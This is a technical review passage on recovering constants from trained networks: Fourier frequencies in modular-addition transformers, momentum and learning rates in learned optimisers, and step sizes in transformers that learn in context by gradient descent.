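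Another approach is to train an imitator on the network's outputs and read off the imitator's weights. *Sequencing the Neurome* (Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues, 2024) recovered 1.6 million parameters this way, each to within 0.0001, by assuming a known architecture and a standard random starting point for training. The choice of queries is critical. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) trained imitators of a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. After training on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the imitators closely matched the network's outputs on those images, but their weights were mostly wrong. Adding copies of the images with random noise that raised every pixel, or lowered every pixel, led to almost perfect recovery.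 Agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same weights.

All of these are small networks of simple design, and none is a transformer.

### Why the weights are not yet the algorithm

Even a complete and correct set of weights leaves most of the work undone. Alex had every weight of the Jane Street network from the start, and it still took him a long time to find out that the network computed MD5. A much smaller case shows the difficulty:

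f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3).

The kinks are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the slope changes are 1, 2, 2 and 2. Reordering and rescaling leave all eight numbers unchanged, but an analyst can't tell from any one of them that the network squares whole numbers from 0 to 4. The analyst has to add up the slopes (1, 3, 5, 7) and recognise that sums of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 are squares. It also isn't obvious from the list of constants that this description fails for other inputs. For example, f(2.5) is 6.5 instead of 6.25, and f(5) is 23 instead of 25.

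In larger networks, the constants that matter are often patterns across hundreds of weights, and a standard form doesn't show which pattern to look for. For example, 14 is one of the key frequencies in Nanda's network, but no single weight equals 14. The frequency is still a sound candidate for a constant, because reordering the neurons only reorders their waves, and rescaling a neuron changes the height of its wave but not its frequency.

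## Recovering the frequencies in networks that do modular arithmetic

Modular addition is the standard test case for recovering constants from a trained network. The task is small, anyone can check the answers, and several groups have analyzed the same kind of network. They broadly agree on how to find the frequencies and on the formula that uses them, but since 2023 they have disagreed about how the network computes that formula.

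### The network

The addition network that Nanda and colleagues trained has one attention layer and one hidden layer. Its input has the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and it outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network first looks up an embedding for a and another for b. Each embedding is a list of 128 numbers, which training sets along with the other weights.

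The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest until it had made about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

### Finding the frequencies

The embedding table has a row for each number and 128 columns. Any one column assigns a height to each number from 0 to 112, so it can be plotted as a curve. In the curve's Fourier transform, the wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. At the number a, that wave has reached the angle wa, with

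w = 2πk/113.

Only 56 frequencies are distinct, because at whole numbers a wave of frequency 113 − k is the same as one of frequency k, except possibly in sign. Nanda and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency across all 128 columns. Only six had appreciable strength, whereas a table of random numbers would contain all 56 at roughly similar strengths.

The later layers hardly use one of these six frequencies, so the analyst also needs to check which ones affect the output. Two matrices lead from the hidden neurons to the logits, and mainly their product matters, so Nanda and colleagues multiplied them to get a single map from each neuron to each answer. They then took the Fourier transform along the answers and found only the five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One cosine and one sine at each of these frequencies reproduce the map's 57,856 entries with an error under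 0.55% of the map's size.

### From frequencies to an answer

The network can add two angles with the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then scores each candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The result is 1 when c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. The third step is easy for a network, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate and can serve as output weights. The first two steps are harder, because they multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b, and a layer of weights can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

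For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 sits 44/113 of the way round the circle, at 140.2 degrees, because 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is 44 more than a multiple of 113. The number 20 sits at 54/113, or 172.0 degrees. The two angles add up to 98/113 of a turn. Since 14 × 7 = 98, the number 7 sits there too and scores 1. The neighbouring answer, 8, is 44.6 degrees further on and scores 0.71.

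The answer 15 is a much more dangerous competitor. It sits at 97/113, only 3.2 degrees from the right place, and scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues use an error of 8 to explain why the network needs several frequencies. The following is an illustrative calculation made here, which gives all five frequencies equal weight:

| Frequency | Score of 7 (correct) | Score of 15 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
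| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 1.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | 1.418 |
| All five | 5 | 1.395 | 3.6 |

Frequency 14 alone separates 7 from 15 by about 0.0015, which a little noise would erase. All five frequencies together separate them by about 3.6, mostly because frequencies 35 and 52 put 15 on the far side of the circle from 7. By the same calculation, the wrong answers hardest to separate from the right one differ from it by 16, and the margin is still about 2.4.

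### Evidence that the network works this way

To test whether the network really adds angles, Nanda and colleagues checked the hidden layer's activations along the ten directions that the output map reads. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

The identity requires equal sizes and opposite signs, and the network came within about 2% of that. In each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance.

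They traced at least some of the products to the attention layer, which multiplies the values it copies by attention weights. In each head, the attention to a was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, at a single frequency. Two heads multiply these waves by copied waves of the same frequency, which is 35 in one head and 52 in the other. The other two heads seem only to amplify the embeddings. Each of the 433 hidden neurons that they replaced with formulas mainly followed a single frequency.

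The ablations provide causal evidence. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for random guessing among 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace the logits with the fitted five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

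Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything the explanation leaves out even improved the network's performance, so the explanation apparently omits only noise and nothing that helps the network on this task.

Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also examine copies of the network saved earlier in training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The waves then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. That accuracy then improved suddenly as the network lost what it had memorised.

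### One formula, many sets of frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training four times from different random starting weights. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on the same task. All six networks use the same formula, but each has its own frequencies:

| Network (modulus 113) | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main transformer | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
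| Repeat 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Repeat 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Repeat 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Repeat 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |
| Recurrent network | 6, 15, 20, 29, 47, 54 |

In the four repeats, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it. Many networks therefore use the same formula, each with its own key frequencies.

In Rangamani's ablations, removing any single frequency from the recurrent network left it at least 99.4% accurate. Removing two had no effect, but accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and 0.885%, which is chance, with all six. An analyst who removed one frequency at a time and looked only at accuracy might conclude that none of them mattered. Loss is more sensitive because it rises as soon as the right answer's margin over the others shrinks, whereas accuracy falls only when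 a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

Two studies from 2026 explain where the frequencies come from. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the training data. In modular addition, raising one input by 1 always moves the answer along by 1, so the statistics that drive early training are shifts of one another. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such a shift and change only in phase. The paper shows that each frequency in a neuron therefore grows almost independently of the rest when the starting weights are small. Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks every weight, erases the frequencies that grow too slowly. In experiments with random labels on 10% of the training examples, a network without weight decay memorised the whole training set and got no test pairs right. A small amount of decay led to almost perfect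 test accuracy, and ten times as much prevented the network from learning.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the frequency that comes to dominate each neuron is the one that starts with the largest strength and the best-aligned input and output phases. It then grows much faster than the neuron's other frequencies. The proof covers networks with small starting weights and a squaring function in place of ReLU. Under those conditions, someone who had the random starting weights could predict the frequencies.

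The number of frequencies is more predictable. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered a network that picks m frequencies at random for modulus n. They proved that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

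For n = 113, an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a margin above 0.1m requires m > 3.9, so four frequencies are enough, close to the three to five in the transformers above. The required number grows with the logarithm of n, so a modulus a thousand times larger would need only about six more. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of widely varying size and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

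Some networks have no small set of key frequencies to recover. In He's experiments, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used all 11 available frequencies to add modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues found that giving such a network a trainable embedding or another layer greatly reduces the number of frequencies it uses.

The number of neurons that carry the waves also depends on training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compared learning rules on addition modulo 31, and every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of Fourier computation. With a standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the gradients were rescaled to be equally large for every neuron, that number rose to 254.

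### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) began the dispute over the algorithm with *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the method described above the clock, because it adds angles as a clock adds hours. They also trained a version with constant attention, which can't multiply in the attention layer as the clock requires. This version was just as accurate, so they concluded that it used another method, which they called the pizza.

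A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The resulting logit is

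|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs. The factor is zero when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle, which makes their sum impossible to recover. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A prime modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. Using several frequencies helps, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle will usually be closer together on another.

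Zhong and colleagues tested for the extra factor in several ways. The correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network but not in the ordinary transformer. The pizza formula also predicts that a small change to either input's embedding has the same effect on a logit. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%. Finally, they reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75.5%.

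Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with varying amounts of attention. Those with more attention tended towards the clock algorithm and those with less towards the pizza, and some seemed to combine the two. But by the researchers' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. In others the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers didn't explain the algorithms those networks used. The recovery procedure therefore works well on only some networks, and an analyst can't assume in advance that a given network is one of them.

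Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, reject the division into clocks and pizzas. They looked at the total that enters each hidden neuron before the ReLU, which in all the architectures they studied was close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. This is a sum of waves, with no product in it. If the two phases are equal, then everything a group of neurons receives at one frequency can be calculated from the pizza's midpoint. A true clock can't arise under this model.

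Their most direct evidence comes from networks that Zhong had trained. In both the "clock" and the "pizza", more than 99% of the variation among the neurons at one frequency lay in two dimensions and formed the same filled disc. They then examined hundreds of new networks (the paper gives 703 as the total in one place and as the number per architecture in another). In both kinds of transformer, neurons responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close, which indicates matching phases. Only a network with separate input weights for a and b had neurons with unrelated phases. Their totals therefore varied in four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

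These results make a separate clock algorithm at the first hidden layer unlikely. They don't contradict Zhong's measurements, most of which concern the logits, at the other end of the network. A sum of waves before the ReLU is also compatible with products after it. Squaring shows why:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))² = cos²(wa) + cos²(wb) + 2 cos(wa)cos(wb).

Any function with a component of this kind turns a sum into a product. ReLU has such a component, the |z| term in ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|). *Grokking Can Be Steered* still treats the pizza as a separate algorithm, however, and reports that none of its networks used it. Those networks have separate input weights for a and b, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would not expect a pizza there either.

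The same transform finds the constants whether a network uses the clock or the pizza, because both use the same kind of frequencies. The difference matters more for predicting where the network might fail, since only the pizza should give weak answers for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### Rotations or cosets

Modular addition is one of the simplest examples of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a dial or the reorderings of five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks learn all groups in the same way, by turning each operation into a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a rotation through w(a + b − c) is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the formula for modular addition is a special case of this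 method.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks under the same conditions to combine reorderings. They reported that the networks instead sorted the reorderings into cosets, which are equal-sized classes, like the classes of numbers that share a remainder. McCracken and colleagues take this to refute the claim that matrix multiplication is universal.

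They propose that networks for modular addition also use cosets, but approximate ones. The idea follows the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that remainders for suitable smaller numbers determine a remainder for their product. If c leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, then it must be 10 modulo 91. A prime such as 113 has no useful exact cosets. But a neuron with frequency 14 responds almost equally to 7, 15, 23 and other numbers 8 apart, for the same reason that 15 was a close competitor in the example above. These numbers form an approximate coset. A neuron with frequency 35 groups numbers that are 42 apart, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all the groups.

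This account explains why a network needs several frequencies and why so few are enough. It treats the clock and pizza algorithms as two implementations of one plan, so it can't be used to tell which one a network uses. Part of the account is true by definition, because a neuron whose input is a single wave will always switch on for a run of evenly spaced numbers. The empirical support comes from McCracken and colleagues, who found such neurons across many architectures and moduli and also found that the number of frequencies grew as predicted.

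### Voting among neurons

He and colleagues describe how the neurons' outputs combine. They found that a neuron's output wave is shifted by twice the phase φ of its input wave. With squaring in place of ReLU, a single neuron then adds to the logit for c an amount proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the familiar formula, which supports the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. If the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread phases, their errors cancel and their support for the right answer adds up. He et al. call this majority voting. Each voter is a neuron with its own frequency and phase.

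The factor in front is the pizza's, squared, and the voting doesn't remove it. He and colleagues proved that, in a network with every frequency and perfectly balanced phases, the logits are proportional to

−1 + p/2 (if c = a + b) + p/4 (if c = 2a) + p/4 (if c = 2b),

where p is the modulus and the equalities are modulo p. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer 8 scores 10.5, the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. The network is right, but the runners-up are predictable, which gives an analyst something specific to look for in the logits.

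The proof assumes squaring, but the trained network used ReLU. To justify the switch, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions and tested it without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the network depends on the part of ReLU that turns sums into products. The experiments used networks with many more neurons than the task needs, and the exact balance in the theorem is an idealisation. The transformers with three to five frequencies don't meet the theorem's conditions, so the formula for the runners-up need not hold for them.

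### Numbers in language models

Language models also represent numbers with waves, but with more familiar periods, including 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave's period is the distance after which it repeats. For comparison, frequency 14 with modulus 113 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.07.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that pretrained language models add numbers using both low-frequency and high-frequency waves. The low-frequency waves give the approximate size of the answer, and the high-frequency waves determine details such as whether it is odd or even. Models they trained from scratch on addition used only low-frequency waves and were less accurate. Giving these models the number embeddings from a pretrained model fixed this, which suggests that models learn the high-frequency waves from ordinary text.

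In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted an explicit formula to the activations of three mid-sized models. The formula represents each number a with a linear term plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term stretches the circles traced by the cosines and sines into a kind of helix. For 27 + 35, the wave of period 10 gives the last digit, 2, and the wave of period 100 distinguishes 62 from 12 or 92. Interventions on the helix changed the models' answers, so the models use it to compute them. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with a version of the clock, but did not establish exactly how the models turn the helices for a and b into the one for a + b.

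These periods probably come from the data, because people write numbers in base ten. An analyst could have guessed 10 and 100 before opening the model, unlike 14 or 35. The fit is also weaker evidence than it was for the small transformers. Those networks improved when Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the formula, whereas a language model uses the same activations for many tasks besides addition.

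## Recovering step sizes and time constants from learned update rules

The constants in a modular-addition network describe how it represents numbers, but some other networks contain a learning procedure, whose constants include step sizes and time constants. A step size determines how large each correction is, and a time constant determines how long old evidence keeps its influence. People who train networks tune the same quantities by hand, so an analyst who recovers one can often compare it with a value from theory or from a search.

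### Update functions

Gradient descent changes each parameter by −η times its gradient. In practice, most people use rules that also keep some memory of earlier gradients, such as momentum, RMSProp and Adam. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained a recurrent network to take the place of these rules. They call such a network a learned optimiser. At step k it takes in the gradient g of one parameter x, updates its state h (a list of numbers that it carries from step to step), and changes the parameter by a weighted sum of the new state:

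h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1).

Each parameter has its own state, but all parameters share F and w. Training adjusted F and w to minimize the average loss over a run.

The state has many dimensions, and its individual entries mean little. But if the analyst holds the state fixed, the optimiser reduces to a single curve, with the gradient going in and the change to the parameter coming out. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this curve the update function. The familiar rules have recognisable curves:

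| Rule | Update function |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A straight line with slope −η |
| Gradient clipping | A line that goes flat beyond a threshold |
| Momentum | A line that moves up or down with the accumulated velocity |
| RMSProp | A line whose slope depends on the size of recent gradients |

The steepness of the curve at g = 0 is the effective learning rate in that state. Suppose an optimiser changes a parameter by −0.01 when the gradient is 1, by −0.02 when it is 2, and by −0.03 when it is 10 or 100. Its effective learning rate is 0.01, and it clips gradients at about 3.

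The researchers trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks:

| Task | What the optimiser adjusts |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | The coefficients of randomly generated problems |
| Rosenbrock function | Two coordinates, on a surface with a curved valley |
| Two moons | 8,577 parameters of a network that separates two crescents of points |
| MNIST | 82,250 parameters of a network that classifies handwritten digits |

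For comparison, they tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam on each task by trying 2,500 settings of each rule. The learned optimisers had the lowest average loss on all four tasks. A fast start lowers this average, however, and momentum eventually reached a lower loss than the learned optimiser on linear regression.

All four update functions bend at large gradients, but the bend doesn't matter much for every optimiser. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fall on the straight part of the curve, so a threshold recovered from the network could have almost no effect on its behaviour. On the Rosenbrock function, some gradients are well into the flat part. The function is (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², and its slope in x is −2 at (0, 0), on the valley floor, but −4,006 at (−2, −1), a corner of the region in which runs started. Without a limit on the step, a step size that suits the valley would move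 the parameter far away from such a corner. The MNIST optimiser doesn't have a threshold in the usual sense, because its curve turns back towards zero at large gradients. The researchers saw this in several training runs and could not explain its purpose.

### Momentum from a fixed point

Momentum adds each new gradient to a velocity that decays at a constant rate:

v(k+1) = βv(k) + g(k).

With β = 0.9, a gradient counts in full when it arrives, 0.9 as much one step later, and about 0.35 as much after ten steps. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the velocity roughly reflects the last 10 gradients. Small differences in β have a large effect near 1, where raising β from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles this window from about 50 steps to about 100.

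A learned optimiser has no β in its code. To find one, Maheswaranathan and colleagues first looked for a fixed point, a state h* that stays where it is as long as the gradient is zero. They searched by computer for states that minimise ½‖F(h, 0) − h‖². Close to a fixed point, even a very nonlinear F is approximately linear:

h(k+1) − h* ≈ J(h(k) − h*) + b g(k).

J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each entry of the new state depends on each entry of the old one, and b gives the direction in which a gradient pushes the state. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue β, the equation becomes

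v(k+1) = βv(k) + αg(k),

which is the momentum rule. (If β is a complex number, its magnitude sets the rate of decay.)

For example, take a state with two entries, p and q, and a Jacobian J with 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. The next p is 0.5p + 0.4q, and the next q is 0.4p + 0.5q. At each step, the sum p + q shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and the difference p − q by a factor of 0.1. This optimiser has a momentum of 0.9, although 0.9 is not an entry of J. These two factors are the eigenvalues of J, and they stay the same under a change of coordinates for the state, even though the entries of J change. The coefficient α does depend on the coordinates. Doubling the scale used to measure v doubles α and halves the weight with which v affects the parameter, so only the product of α and that weight is a constant.

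This analysis applies only if the optimiser operates near the fixed point. It did on the first three tasks, since the states from all test problems converged to a single point. One or two eigenvectors at that point accounted for the momentum, and moving the state along them shifted the update function up or down, as momentum would.

The best evidence comes from an optimiser for linear regression, examined partway through training. Its Jacobian had one eigenvalue well apart from the rest. That eigenvalue and the corresponding learning rate matched both the best settings found by search and the theoretical optimum. When the researchers kept only this direction of the state, the optimiser behaved almost exactly as before. Few recovered constants have passed both a comparison with an independent prediction and a reconstruction test. With more training, the optimiser began to outperform momentum,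 so momentum alone no longer described its behaviour.

Theory can supply a prediction here because the best momentum depends on the shape of the problem. In the simplest case, a quadratic loss whose largest curvature is κ times its smallest, the classical choice is

β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))²,

or 0.67 for κ = 100.

### Learning rates that depend on the state

A fully trained optimiser has a built-in schedule that changes its effective learning rate over the course of a run. On linear regression and MNIST, the rate rose and then fell even when the optimiser received only zeros as input. This happens because the optimiser's state starts away from the fixed point and drifts towards it along directions that don't affect the parameter but do change the slope of the update function.

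The learning rate also depends on recent gradients. When the researchers held the input at a constant nonzero value, the fixed point moved. The fixed points for different gradients formed an S-shaped curve, and the update function became shallower towards either end. A run of large gradients therefore moves the state into a region with a lower learning rate. RMSProp produces a similar effect by tracking the average squared gradient. On each task, the lowest learning rate along the curve was close to the best fixed learning rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this is because momentum can't lower its learning rate when gradients are large, so it has to use the low rate all the time.

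The MNIST optimiser's states settled anywhere along a line of fixed points. One eigenvalue was about 1, so the position on this line doesn't decay. The learning rate varied along the line. The optimiser used higher rates for later layers than for earlier ones and lower rates for biases than for weights, although its only input was the gradient. It may have been responding to the size of the gradients, which differed between these groups, but the researchers stress that they found only a correlation. Momentum was spread over several eigenvectors, so no single value describes it.

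### A gradient step inside a transformer

A transformer can also adapt to examples without changing its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) studies a case simple enough to solve on paper. Each prompt contains N examples and a query. Each example pairs an input x_i, a list of numbers, with a target y_i = w·x_i. The coefficients w stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples. Most experiments used 10 examples per prompt and 10 numbers per input. The researchers also removed the softmax from the attention layer, which leaves linear attention.

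One way to estimate w is to start from zero and take a gradient step on the squared error over the examples,

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)².

The gradient at zero is −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i. After a step of size η, the prediction for a query x is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x).

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the prompt contains the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. With η = 0.4, the estimate of w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 6.

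A linear attention head computes sums of this form. The key matrix has to pick out x_i from each example and the query matrix x from the query, so their dot product is x_i·x. The value matrix picks out y_i, and the output matrix multiplies the total by η/N. (The published construction also flips a sign and flips it back at the end.) Von Oswald and colleagues therefore had weights that implement one gradient step before they looked at a trained network.

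### Comparing trained and constructed weights

The trained weights won't match the construction entry by entry, because only the key-query and value-output products matter in an attention layer. Without a softmax, one can also multiply the first product by any nonzero number and divide the second by the same number without changing the layer's output. Von Oswald and colleagues fixed the scale by dividing the key-query product by the average of its diagonal and multiplying the value-output product by that average. For instance, if the diagonal averages 0.5 and the entry that multiplies y is 0.304, the corrected entry is 0.152. With 10 examples, the step size is 10 × 0.152 = 1.52.

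After the correction, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a result that performed as well as either. This is a demanding test because averaging preserves the function only if the two networks have the same constants in the same places. For example, a network with the factors 2 and 3 and another with the factors 6 and 1 both multiply by 6, but their average has the factors 4 and 2 and multiplies by 8.

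The trained layer and the gradient step also gave almost the same predictions on 10,000 new prompts, and their predictions responded to changes in the query in almost the same way. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, both got worse by the same amount. A step size that suits one range is too large for a wider one, so this shared decline is good evidence that the layer has a fixed step size.

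### What the step size should be

ICLR Blogposts (2024), in a replication of this work, derived a formula for the best step size on any given sample of prompts and found that it agreed with a search. With a known distribution of inputs, one can also calculate the value in advance. The following calculation was made for this report. Let S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ. Averaged over all possible w, the squared error is proportional to the average of

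tr[(I − (η/N)S)²],

where tr is the trace. This is smallest when

η/N = average of tr S / average of tr S².

For inputs uniform on (−1, 1), each number has an average square of 1/3 and an average fourth power of 1/5. With 10 examples of 10 numbers, tr S averages 100/3. The trace of S² is the sum of (x_i·x_j)² over all pairs of examples. The 10 pairs that match an example with itself average 10/5 + 90/9 = 12 each, and the other 90 average 10/9 each, for a total of 220. Therefore

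η = 10 × (100/3)/220 ≈ 1.52.

The same calculation for other training data gives:

| Inputs (10 numbers each) | Examples | Best η | Value in the weights, η/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on (−1, 1) | 10 | 1.52 | 0.152 |
| Uniform on (−1, 1) | 100 | 2.73 | 0.027 |
| Uniform on (−0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 6.06 | 0.606 |
| Gaussian with variance 1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.048 |

Von Oswald and colleagues found their step size by searching over 10,000 prompts, but they don't state its value. They describe their inputs as uniform on (−1, 1), which would make it 1.52, but two of their other numbers don't fit that range. With 100 examples, the eigenvalues of S would average 33.3, but the largest they report in 10,000 prompts is 17.2. With 10 examples, the best single step would leave an average squared error of 1.65, but they report a loss of about 0.2 after one gradient step. Inputs on (−0.5, 0.5) fit much better.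 The eigenvalues would average 8.3, and the remaining error would be 0.41, or 0.21 if the program halves the squared error, as many do. The trained layers therefore probably had a step size near 6.06. Someone who read that value from the weights and compared it with 1.52 might wrongly conclude that the layer wasn't doing gradient descent.

Applying the trained layer repeatedly makes its predictions diverge unless each step is scaled down. Von Oswald and colleagues multiplied the steps by 0.75, while ICLR Blogposts needed 0.70, and the larger step size also explains this small difference. In theory, repeated steps converge on every prompt if the factor is below 2N/(ηλ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S. With η = 6.06 and the paper's largest eigenvalue for 10 examples, 4.6, the limit is 0.72.

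### Why training arrives at a gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that no other setting of a single linear attention layer does better on this task. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs and some noise in the targets. The ideal method would be ridge regression, a standard way of fitting coefficients to noisy data, but it involves inverting a matrix built from the examples, and one layer of linear attention can't do that. Mahankali and colleagues showed that minimising the training loss amounts to getting as close as possible to the ridge solution on average. The closest the layer can get is one gradient step, and only one step size achieves it. In this setting, their formula for the value in the weights works out to

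1/(N + d + 1 + σ²),

where d is the number of inputs and σ² the variance of the noise. (The simplification is again a calculation made here.) The formula agrees with the last row of the table above, where N and d are 10, there is no noise, and the value is 1/21.

According to Mahankali and colleagues, a concurrent paper by Zhang and others proved that an idealised form of training finds the global minimum. Together, these results explain why the match with the construction is so close. They also make the match less surprising, because the architecture allows hardly any other solution.

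Mahankali and colleagues also extended their theory to other kinds of training data. If the inputs vary more in some directions than others, the best layer takes a gradient step with a different step size for each direction. If the targets come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, the best layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression. An analyst who recovers this procedure therefore learns about the architecture and the inputs, but can't conclude that the training targets were linear.

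This bears on whether the layer has an objective of its own. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their transformers as mesa-optimisers with the regression loss L as the inner objective. But a single layer never computes L or compares candidate values of w. It computes one weighted sum, which also has a standard description as kernel smoothing, where the prediction is the sum of the example targets weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the kernel smoothing description fits only a single layer. In a deeper network, each layer can reduce the error left by the previous one, and the case for an inner objective depends mainly on these networks.

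### A curvature constant in deeper networks

With two or more layers, the trained transformers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that they were also adjusting the inputs. Before the next step, each layer replaces every input x with

x − γSx,

where γ is a constant. This changes each eigenvalue λ of S, which measures the curvature of the loss in one direction, to λ(1 − γλ)². Gradient descent is slow when the curvatures differ widely, since a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. With γ = 0.099, curvatures of 1, 3 and 7 become 0.81, 1.48 and 0.66. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from 7 to about 2.2.

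The researchers read γ from the weights of two-layer networks that they had trained on prompts of different lengths:

| Examples per prompt | Recovered γ | 1/γ | Largest curvature in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 0.099 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 17.9 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 34.5 | 17.2 |

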